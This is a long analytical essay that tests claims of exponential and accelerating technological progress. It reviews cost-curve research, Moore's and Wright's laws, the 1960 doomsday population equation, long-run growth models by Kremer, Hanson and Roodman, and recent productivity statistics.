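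Most of the top group's gain came from Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company. The median company in the group grew by 13.6% a year, barely faster than the S&P 500's 12.9%. General Electric, also in the top ten, lost more than half its market value. Ismail and his co-authors had derived their model partly from Google, Amazon and Apple, so those companies' high scores are unsurprising.

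The bottom ten included two oil refiners, a pipeline company and Fannie Mae, a mortgage company that the US government has controlled since 2008. OpenExO argues that their industries don't explain their low profits, because Exxon Mobil had higher margins than the two refiners. But Exxon also produces oil, which is a different business from refining. OpenExO also claims that the top ten used their assets 11.7 times better, but Fannie Mae's trillions of dollars in mortgages probably explain most of that gap. The hospital company HCA, also in the bottom ten, earned $1.18 in revenue for each dollar of assets, more than the top group's median of 88 cents.

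OpenExO scored the companies before most of the period it measured, so it could not simply have chosen them after seeing how they performed. Its results show that a few technology giants had an exceptional decade, but not whether the advice works, because OpenExO did not follow companies that adopted the model later or compare them with similar companies that did not. OpenExO's *The Outstanding Performance of ExOs* estimates the general advantage at about fourfold, a tenth of the headline figure.

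### People do underestimate compound growth

The best defence of these books is that, despite their exaggeration, they teach arithmetic that readers need. Azhar quotes the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest shortcoming is its "inability to understand the exponential function", and psychologists have good evidence that people find such growth hard to judge. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially. Often two-thirds of them gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. In 2009, the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found that households with a stronger tendency to underestimate exponential growth borrowed more and saved less.

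These experiments support the advice to calculate instead of guessing. A manager who expects a component to improve by 40% a year should work out that it will be about 29 times better in ten years, because intuition will probably suggest far less. However, Wagenaar and Sagaria chose series that were exponential. A manager with a new product does not know whether its growth will continue, and people also overestimate growth. The research firm Gartner expected 3D printing, mobile robots and home health monitoring to take off in 2009, and according to ITIF none had done so ten years later.

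Azhar also argues that laws and institutions change only linearly, which opens an "exponential gap" between them and technology. The futurist Andrew Curry replies in *We should beware "the lure of the exponential"* that regulation does catch up, because fast-growing technologies create problems that eventually bring a response. He cites the growing debate over how to control the largest technology companies. He also borrows the writer Stewart Brand's argument that governments and cultures are supposed to change slowly, since this keeps a society stable while businesses experiment. Even if both arguments are right, a government can still respond too late to prevent serious damage.

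Curry and the economist John Kay both point out that consultants have a commercial reason to exaggerate. If the pace of change is unprecedented, clients need new advice urgently and cannot rely on what worked before. Kay made this complaint in 2004, in *Why the future is not quite what it used to be*, before any of these books appeared. He noted that forecasters at the Hudson Institute in the 1960s had been impressively right about information technology but had also expected personal flying platforms and artificial moons to light cities.

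Azhar's neighbourhood in London shows that people have faced such rapid change before. He writes that his house stood in a field in 1895, and that by 1925 the area had roads, electricity, running water and telephones and looked much as it does today. Someone who lived there for those thirty years saw daily life change more than most Londoners have since 1995, even though nothing there improved as fast as computer chips do.

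## Do individual technologies improve exponentially?

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, Oxford and MIT have found from records of cost and performance that many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage a year for decades at a time. The percentage differs enormously between technologies, and for computing it has increased over more than a century. Business writers usually assume that computing improves exponentially, and argue about how far the pattern extends to other technologies.

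### A century of computing

The longest records are six series covering information storage, bandwidth and speed of computation, with each of the three measured both in physical terms and per dollar. Five go back to the nineteenth century, starting with punch cards for storage and mechanical calculators for computation. Koh and Magee, the MIT researchers who compiled the data in 2006, concluded that all six trends were approximately exponential, but Nagy and colleagues later rejected a pure exponential for all six.

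Nagy and colleagues tested this by fitting a more flexible family of curves, y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the curve's level and speed. Growth is exponential when λ is zero and slower when λ is positive. When λ is negative, it is the hyperbolic growth described earlier, x′ = kx^(1+ε), with ε equal to −λ. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks by a constant amount each year. If λ is −0.1, for example, a doubling time of two years gets about 25 days shorter every year and reaches zero after 29 years.

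In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, so doubling times had been shrinking. But two exponentials joined at a break also fitted well, so this does not show that the growth was hyperbolic. The economist William Nordhaus had already found such a break in computing speed around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues compared the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The broken exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to establish which model was best.

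The choice between a broken exponential and a hyperbola still matters. If computing sped up only once, when electronics replaced moving parts, it may have improved exponentially ever since. Each fitted hyperbola instead implies a date for a finite-time singularity, but the margins of error were too large for the dates to mean much. Nagy and colleagues expect the broken exponential to forecast poorly, since anyone who allows one break has no reason to rule out another. That is a fair objection to using it for forecasts, but the rate of improvement may still have changed abruptly in the past.

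### Does progress depend on time or on production?

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Economists now apply Wright's law to many products and often explain it as learning by doing. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. The difference matters for policy because a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them if Wright's law holds, but not if their cost depends only on time.

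*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer. The data covered each technology's unit cost and production for 10 to 39 consecutive years. The researchers fitted each formula to the data available at a past date and compared its forecasts with the actual costs that followed. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. However, the Wright's law forecasts used actual production figures for the forecast year, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

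The engineer Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production doubles every three years while cost halves every six, then cost falls by 11% a year and by 29% with each doubling of production, and both descriptions fit equally well. Production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases. François Lafond and colleagues later confirmed in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that the two laws' forecasts were about equally accurate. When one law predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

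The two explanations can be separated only when production departs from its trend. Research summarised in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs in American military production during the Second World War. Solar power may provide another test. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if installations kept growing at their present exponential rates, so growth must slow before then. Moore's law implies that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour by 2050, while Wright's law implies $12–15 under plausible scenarios.

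In Nagy and colleagues' data, information technology improved faster than other technologies, but the costs of many others followed the same kind of curve. This also contradicts the common view that computing is an exception. The paper quotes Bill Gates as saying that exponential improvement is rare and that people have been "spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

### How quickly do forecasts go wrong?

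A trend can be exponential on average and still predict individual years poorly. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by the average amount plus a random shock. If a factory fire or a silicon shortage raises the cost one year, the expected cost in every later year is also higher in this model.

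The model predicts how fast forecast errors grow. In its simplest form, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from accumulating shocks and the second from not knowing the true trend. With five yearly changes, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty, so the typical error on a logarithmic scale, which is proportional to the square root, grows about ninefold. Farmer and Lafond checked this pattern with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the number of years ahead much as predicted, but they were larger overall because unusually fast or slow years of progress tend to be followed by more of the same. The model fitted well after they allowed for this.

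Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013, and their cost had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. The method gives a median forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% range from about 2 cents to $1.10, and a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The median forecast has been close so far. It implies about 30 cents for 2023, and Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual figure at 26 cents.

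Progress across the 53 technologies was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, though few series were long enough to test this. Recent energy forecasts have instead underestimated progress. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, both statistical models and expert surveys predicted 2019 costs that turned out too high in five of six energy technologies.

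Farmer and Lafond's constant trends do not contradict the shrinking doubling times in the century-long series. Most of their series cover only 10 to 40 years, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of up to 50 years.

### Very unequal rates

The costs in Farmer and Lafond's data, adjusted for inflation, show how little two "exponential" technologies may have in common.

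| Technology | Years of data | Change in cost per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | 21 | −8% | 9 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 18 | −3% | 23 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | no clear trend | – |
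| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | – |

The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend, and after inflation coal costs about what it did in 1890. Technologies that improved faster had larger yearly shocks, which makes their progress harder to predict, so a forecaster should be less confident about DNA sequencing than about milk.

Magee and colleagues measured performance instead of cost, and in 2016 they reported improvement rates for 28 technologies, from about 3% a year for electric motors to about 65% for optical telecommunications. Performance doubles in 23 years at 3% a year and in about three years at 25%. Few other technologies have decades of good measurements, so Magee's group looked for a substitute in patents. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) reports a correlation of 0.76 between a patent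 measure and measured rates.

Singh and colleagues then estimated improvement rates for 1,757 technologies that together account for 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. They used each patent's centrality, which measures how often it lies on the chains of citations that link other patents. Patents in fast-improving fields tend to be more central. They estimated this relationship from 30 technologies with known rates, then applied it to the others.

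An estimated 83% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% by less than 12.5%. Only 201 improve faster than computer chips, which improve by 36.5% a year, and more than half of those 201 are in computing and communications. Drugs improve by about 7% a year, doubling in ten years, and internal combustion engines by 14%, doubling in about five. The slowest field, mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, improves by 1.9% a year and takes about 37 years to double.

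The general pattern is probably right, because the estimates are spread out much like the measured rates. Individual figures are less reliable. The estimate for electric motors is 8.8% a year, almost three times the rate Magee's group measured, although the patent category also includes other machines. The highest estimates exceed anything in the measured data. The estimate for network management software is 229% a year, but researchers have rarely measured the long-term performance of such software. The method also assumes exponential improvement by assigning each field a single constant rate, so its estimates cannot test whether improvement is exponential.

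The parts of a product can improve at very different rates. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of renewable power into components, using about 20,000 data points from more than 60 countries. Solar panels have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990, and so have the other costs of building a solar plant, such as installation and permits. Wind turbines have become only 4% cheaper a year, and the other costs of wind farms have not fallen at all. Wind power is therefore a real example of the product described at the start, in which one part gets cheaper exponentially while the rest does not. If these trends continue, it will cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never less than about $35.

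### Where the trend broke in computing

The best-known break came in 2004, when processors' clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes per second, stopped rising exponentially. Engineers had been able to raise it because smaller transistors needed less voltage. Once the voltage stopped falling, faster chips became too hot, so engineers put several processors on each chip instead. Kurzweil's 2005 book showed clock speed rising until 2016, based on a 2002 industry projection, but MIRI notes that the actual increase fell far short.

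Growth in memory-chip capacity slowed in stages. For twenty years, the capacity of new main-memory chips quadrupled every three years, or doubled every 18 months. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Prices of the faster memory used inside processors fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard disk prices remained fairly flat for some time after the 2011 floods in Thailand, although the flooding was temporary. Computation per dollar, by contrast, was still improving exponentially in the early 2010s, according to MIRI's data.

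Whether Moore's law still holds depends partly on what counts as a chip. Nvidia's A100 AI processor, from 2020, has 54 billion transistors, and its Rubin processor, presented in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is a doubling about every two years, as Moore forecast in 1975. But the A100 has one main piece of silicon and Rubin has two, each close to the largest size manufacturing equipment can print. Per piece of silicon, the number of transistors has doubled only about every three and a half years. Progress has also required growing investment. The genomics article *The real cost of sequencing* describes "Rock's law", by which the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

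Speed comparisons depend even more on definitions. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and the B200, from 2024, at about 2,250 trillion, a sevenfold rise in four years. The B200 can do about 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so a chart that switches formats shows a 29-fold rise. Some of the extra gain is real, because many AI models work well with less precise numbers. But gains from smaller formats cannot continue for long, since four bits can be halved only twice more.

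Buyers also pay more for each chip. CNBC reported in 2023 that the A100 cost about $10,000, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that chips of the B200's generation would cost $30,000–40,000. On these rough figures, 16-bit speed per dollar only about doubled in four years. The research institute Epoch AI estimated from a larger sample that performance per dollar in a fixed number format improves by about 30% a year, doubling in a little over two and a half years.

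The doubling time on Kurzweil's fitted curve was 14 months in 2000 and has shortened since. AI chips have fallen well behind the curve when compared at a fixed number format. If the switch to 4-bit numbers is included, speed per dollar doubled about every 14 to 16 months up to the B200, which is close to the curve. Prices also include Nvidia's large profit margins, so speed per dollar may understate technical progress. Most of the extra speed from the switch came from using less precise numbers, which a believer can reasonably count as an innovation that keeps the trend going. But the doubling time has not kept shrinking as the curve requires.

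### Choices that make a trend look smoother

Kurzweil and the researcher Ilkka Tuomi once argued about whether computing had improved exponentially. Kurzweil replied as if Tuomi had called progress linear, which he had not. MIRI thinks Tuomi used "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it loosely. Even researchers who use the strict definition have to make choices that affect how regular the data look.

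In 2011, Nagy and colleagues plotted only the best computer performance so far, because nobody has complete records of every computer ever built. Such a plot can never fall, and years without progress appear only as wider gaps between points. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records for electronic components. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, it tracked the level that only the top 1% of products reached. In 78% of cases, a period of substantial improvement lasted a single year. On average, the first year's jump accounted for 79% of the improvement over three years.

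This result comes partly from the study's definition of a substantial improvement as a gain of more than 26% between successive observations. A component that improved by a steady 20% a year would never have met it. Even so, the study shows that a smooth long-term average can hide years of little change. Record performance is also unusual, with only about 1.5% of products in the typical capability coming within a quarter of the leading level. A chart of records therefore shows what the best component can do but is a poor guide to what most buyers get.

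The measured rate also depends on the period chosen. One line drawn through the 32 years of main-memory capacity up to 2010 would give an average doubling time of about 21 months, even though the last doubling took four years. Solar panel prices fell by an average of about 13% a year measured from 1956, but by 10% a year measured from 1980. Farmer and Lafond estimate a trend from only the first and last costs in the chosen period, so one unusual year at either end can change the estimate considerably.

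Finally, researchers can study only technologies with usable records. The 2013 study needed at least ten unbroken years of production figures, which favours products that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement, including petrol, sugar and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how predictable progress is where it happens, but a reader who sees only the chart of the remaining 53 might conclude that every technology gets cheaper. Unit costs can also understate progress, because they count an early television and a much better later one as the same product.

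## Did growth over human history point to a singularity?

Few records of a single technology go back more than a century or two, so researchers studying whether overall progress has accelerated over a longer period often look at population instead. For most of history, better techniques fed more people without making them much richer, so population was a rough measure of technology. World population has grown faster than exponentially over the last ten thousand years, and some of the curves that fit it become infinite around the present.

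### The doomsday equation

The best-known curve comes from three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them. With N for the number of people and t for the year, their equation is

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

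Because the exponent is so close to 1, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The term in brackets reaches zero late in 2026, and the paper's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November.

The equation predicted population well for thirty years. The table compares it with the figures that the economist Michael Kremer used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) and with more recent counts.

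| Year | Equation, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The world's actual population was ahead of the curve until the 1990s. In 1987, Umpleby wrote a follow-up article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in *Papers on World Population*). The forecast then failed completely. In October 2026, a month before the supposed doomsday, the world has a little over 8 billion people.

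Von Foerster and his colleagues did not mean the date literally. They gave it a margin of error of 5.5 years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. TIME reported in 1960 that he did not believe population would become infinite and was using the equation to argue for birth control. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady, and mentions heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one possible measure. But he and his colleagues were serious about how well the equation fit past population growth. They calculated that Elizabeth I, using the population figures of her time, could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

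### More people, more ideas

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get larger, because their members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they can communicate and so act as one large coalition against nature. They did not explain in detail how this would speed up growth.

Kremer gave a two-step economic explanation. First, each person has some chance of inventing something, and an invention takes the same resources to develop however many people use it. Twice as many people therefore produce twice as many useful ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. The second step comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology lets people produce more than they need, they have more surviving children until income per person falls back to its old level, so population grows in step with technology. Together,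 these steps imply that population grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth.

In Kremer's data, which go back a million years, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. This correlation does not show that larger populations caused the faster growth, so he also tested the theory another way. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several land masses off from one another for roughly ten thousand years. If larger populations invent more, the largest land mass should have been the most advanced when European ships renewed contact around 1500.

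Larger regions had denser populations and more advanced technology. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked mainland tools such as the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that the four regions that stayed inhabited would fall in this order by chance only once in 24 times.

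This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but it comes from very few cases. The Old World also had more wild plants and animals suited to farming, which Jared Diamond later made central to his own explanation. Kremer's model fits the size of the effect poorly. When he set it to match the Old World's density, it predicted less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The model also required population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in his million-year data.

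### Why the trend ended

Kremer's full model predicts that hyperbolic growth will end because of rising incomes, not a shortage of food. Families can have only so many children, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can no longer keep up and income per person starts to rise. Beyond a certain income, people choose to have fewer children. Higher wages mean that parents, especially women, give up more income when they spend time on children, and families invest more in educating each child. Demographers call the shift to small families the demographic transition.

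World population grew by about 0.9% a year in the 1920s and 2.0% in the 1960s, its highest rate. By the 1980s growth had slowed to 1.8%. Staying on the doomsday curve would have required growth of 2.7% by 1990 and 3.7% by 2000, but the rate is now below 1%. World output also stopped accelerating. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, it grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and by about 3% a year over the next 25 years. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a widely read blog post, calls 1960 the year the singularity was cancelled. Extra output still made people richer, but it no longer led to a larger population with more inventors.

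In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko puts the break later. He plots one divided by population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. From about 1800, the points follow a line that leads to a singularity in 2030, but they turn away from it after 2000. However, his hyperbola gives about 8.5 billion people for 2000, when there were only 6.1 billion, so growth must have fallen behind it earlier. The gap looks small on his chart because one divided by any large population is close to zero. The slowdown shows up earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in the 1960s.

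Yakovenko also finds that no single hyperbola fits all of history. Growth sped up about fourfold around 1700, and the curve that fits the earlier data does not become infinite until 3130. This undermines the claim that Elizabeth I could have foreseen a doomsday near 2026.

His own forecast is doubtful. It replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. Population has recently grown by about 70 million a year, and at that pace it would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The steep fall comes from a formula that makes population shrink after the peak about as fast as it grew before. In 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

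### Smooth acceleration or a series of jumps?

Other researchers have studied world output, which can keep growing after population levels off. Robin Hanson thinks output has grown in a series of exponential eras, each much faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) estimates how long output took to double in each era. One version of his model adds the eras together, while the version he prefers allows gradual transitions between them.

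| Era | Doubling time, eras added together | Doubling time, gradual transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed, from about 1730 | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred version, output grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and has grown about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. Hanson also counts an earlier speed-up of about 150 times, from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. If the next era brought a similar jump, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought such an era might begin within a century. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the evidence "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he puts it at a month or less.

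Hanson's model, which adds together four eras of growth, fits the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola. But it has eight adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate for each era, while a hyperbola has two or three. His forecast also rests on only three past jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains. Output took about 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than either version of his model gives for the industrial era.

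David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to smooth acceleration but added random shocks. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the growth rate of world output depends on the level of output, and shocks such as an epidemic that delays an invention raise or lower the growth rate. He fitted the model to estimates going back to 10,000 BC and found that the growth rate rises with output to the power of 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This effect is weaker than in Kremer's model, where the growth rate doubles when output does, but it still leads to a singularity. In the fitted model, starting from output in 2019, the median date of the singularity is 2047, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10⁶⁹.

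That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and recent growth is evidence against it. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which under the model should have made growth much faster, but growth did not speed up that way. Roodman warned that the forecast conflicts with the laws of physics and with the steady growth of American output per person, which has averaged about 1.7% a year since 1820. He treated the forecast as a sign that growth might change greatly in either direction. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of a large increase, but that output could also collapse if economic activity destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources.

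Most of the historical estimates also lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what his model predicts. If the model had the right amount of randomness, only about a fifth would. Actual growth may have been more erratic than the estimates, since historians have to fill long gaps between a few uncertain figures.

Roodman's better argument comes from economic theory. Doubling the number of workers and machines roughly doubles output, and improving technology at the same time more than doubles it. If some of the extra output goes into more workers, machines and research, growth accelerates. Standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate. Roodman therefore finds the last two centuries of steady growth harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*,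 his account for general readers, adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though nobody can be sure that the current one will.

The two models lead to different expectations about future growth. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that if history consists of separate eras, growth may stay slower for now than a smooth curve implies, then jump to a much faster rate.

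### How much do we know about growth before 1500?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, doubts that the data can support either picture of the distant past. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concludes that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single jump fits the evidence at least as well. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much early growth came from innovation.

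Many of the datasets share a source, so using several of them does not solve the problem. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all his estimates before 1500. Kremer used the same atlas. The economic historian Brad De Long built his output series from Kremer's population figures, and Hanson used De Long's series.

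A modest error in the population estimates is enough to remove the acceleration. Kremer's table gives 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these figures, average growth rose from about 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% afterwards. If the population in the year 1 was actually 255 million, or 50% higher, growth instead fell from 0.042% to 0.034%.

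One commenter on Garfinkel's post accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to use, but still favours smooth acceleration. The commenter argues that growth kept speeding up after 1500, where the data are better, and that three separate exponentials fit this period badly. The commenter adds that the idea of a sudden industrial break comes partly from how people tell the story of the Industrial Revolution, which is not strong evidence either. Another commenter replied that historians can name specific causes for the big shifts, whereas continuous acceleration is harder to explain in concrete terms.

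Roodman objected, in a comment under Garfinkel's post, that Garfinkel had tested only whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to output, when a growth rate that rises with any positive power of output leads to a singularity. Roodman is correct, but finding a positive power in the older data would not show that growth was heading toward a singularity. A long period of slow exponential growth followed by a faster one would also give a positive power, even though neither period leads to a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Cold Takes, the blog of Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

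Garfinkel has the stronger case about the period before 1500, but his critics are right that growth then accelerated over several centuries, which a single sudden jump does not explain well. The evidence therefore supports a few centuries of acceleration that ended in the 1960s and 1970s, but not a trend from the Stone Age toward a singularity in the twenty-first century.

### Could AI restore the missing link?

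Kremer's explanation also gives believers a reason to think the slowdown could be temporary. Industrial machines replaced much human labour, but they could not do research. Slate Star Codex argues that AI able to do research would let rising output increase the number of researchers again, because companies could spend their income on computers to run more of it. The number of researchers would then no longer depend on how many children people have, and it could grow much faster than it ever did through births. Raising and training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, while a company can copy a working AI system as soon as it has the hardware.

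The argument requires AI that can replace researchers in most of their work, because otherwise the remaining human tasks would slow down the rest. It also requires the number of AI researchers to grow at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find. It does not depend on the disputed figures for ancient populations, but history cannot show that either condition will hold, because every past inventor was human.

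If both did hold, growth might look normal until quite late. The long reply to Garfinkel describes a scenario in which an automated part of the economy doubles every one or two years. At 1% of the economy, it would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary good year. At 10%, it would add about five points, and a year or two later about ten.

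## Is technological progress as a whole speeding up now?

Researchers don't agree on how to measure technological progress as a whole. Economists measure how much people produce, while others count patents, papers and citations, and all of these depend on many things besides technology. None of the main measures shows steady acceleration over the past fifty years. The best evidence of a recent change is that American productivity has grown faster since 2019 than it did in the decade before.

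The answer depends partly on how we average across products. Suppose computers double in quality in a year while bread, haircuts and houses stay the same. To get one number, a statistician has to decide how much each product counts. Economists usually weight products by spending, so if people spend little on computing, it counts for little however fast it improves. An engineer who counted calculations would find very rapid progress in the same economy. Spending at least reflects what people want, but nothing about technology itself makes it the right measure.

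Patent counts avoid the problem of prices but count trivial and important inventions equally. ITIF, the Washington think tank, argues against acceleration by noting that US utility patents grew only 3.8% a year between 2006 and 2015. That rate is faster than productivity growth and doubles patents every 19 years, so it is weak evidence for ITIF's case. It is also weak evidence for acceleration, because companies also file more patents when courts protect them better or when rivals are stockpiling them.

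### Productivity in the United States and other rich countries

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when technology improves, but also when companies buy more machines, manage people better or use idle capacity. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to measure technology's contribution more closely. Its growth is calculated by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from output growth. If output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income and labour the rest, then TFP grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. This remainder still includes better management and any errors in the other figures. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance".

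The table shows approximate growth in output per hour in American business outside farming.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% | 25 years |
| 1973–1990 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 years |
| 2019–2026 | 2.2% | 32 years |

The last figure, from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), covers the period to September 2026. Productivity growth has improved since 2007–2019, but only back to normal levels, as the average since 1947 is 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In manufacturing, where one might expect new technology to have an early effect, productivity has grown only 0.5% a year since late 2019, compared with 2.1% since 1987.

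These figures fall far short of Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If productivity growth had doubled every decade since about 1960, it would now be more than 200% a year. Kurzweil thinks official statistics understate progress, but they would have to miss nearly all of it for his claim to hold.

Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annualised 3.6%, but it was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Revisions also change the picture. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped to raise average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, although earlier output had not changed. *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet, reports that in November the Bureau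 revised annual growth up to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is therefore too small to interpret, but the gap of 0.7 points between the last two periods is probably large enough.

Economists disagree about what caused the rise. ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* reports the view that in late 2025 investment in AI was raising output while companies hired more slowly. Some of that output is the chips and data centres built for AI, which count whether or not anyone later uses them productively. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* describes AI adoption as limited but rising, with early signs of benefits in large firms. Other explanations include the wave of new businesses after the pandemic and workers moving to better-paid, more productive jobs. AI may have contributed, but nobody has convincingly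 measured its share.

Other rich countries have not shared in the rise. Output per hour in western Europe grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, as countries rebuilt and adopted American methods, and by a little over 2% a year over the next 25 years. In Britain, growth in output per hour fell from about 2% a year before the 2008 financial crisis to around 0.5% after it. The European Central Bank calculated that output per hour in the euro area rose by 0.9% in total between late 2019 and mid-2024, compared with 6.7% in the United States. European companies can buy the same chips and software, so a general acceleration of technology should have helped them too, unless it reaches them with a long delay.

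### Gordon's special century

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the fastest progress is behind us. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a special century, in which electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and the telephone changed almost every part of daily life. By his estimates, American total factor productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970. It then grew by 0.6% a year until 1994, by 1.0% a year in the decade to 2004, when companies were adopting computers and the internet, and by 0.4% a year in the decade after that.

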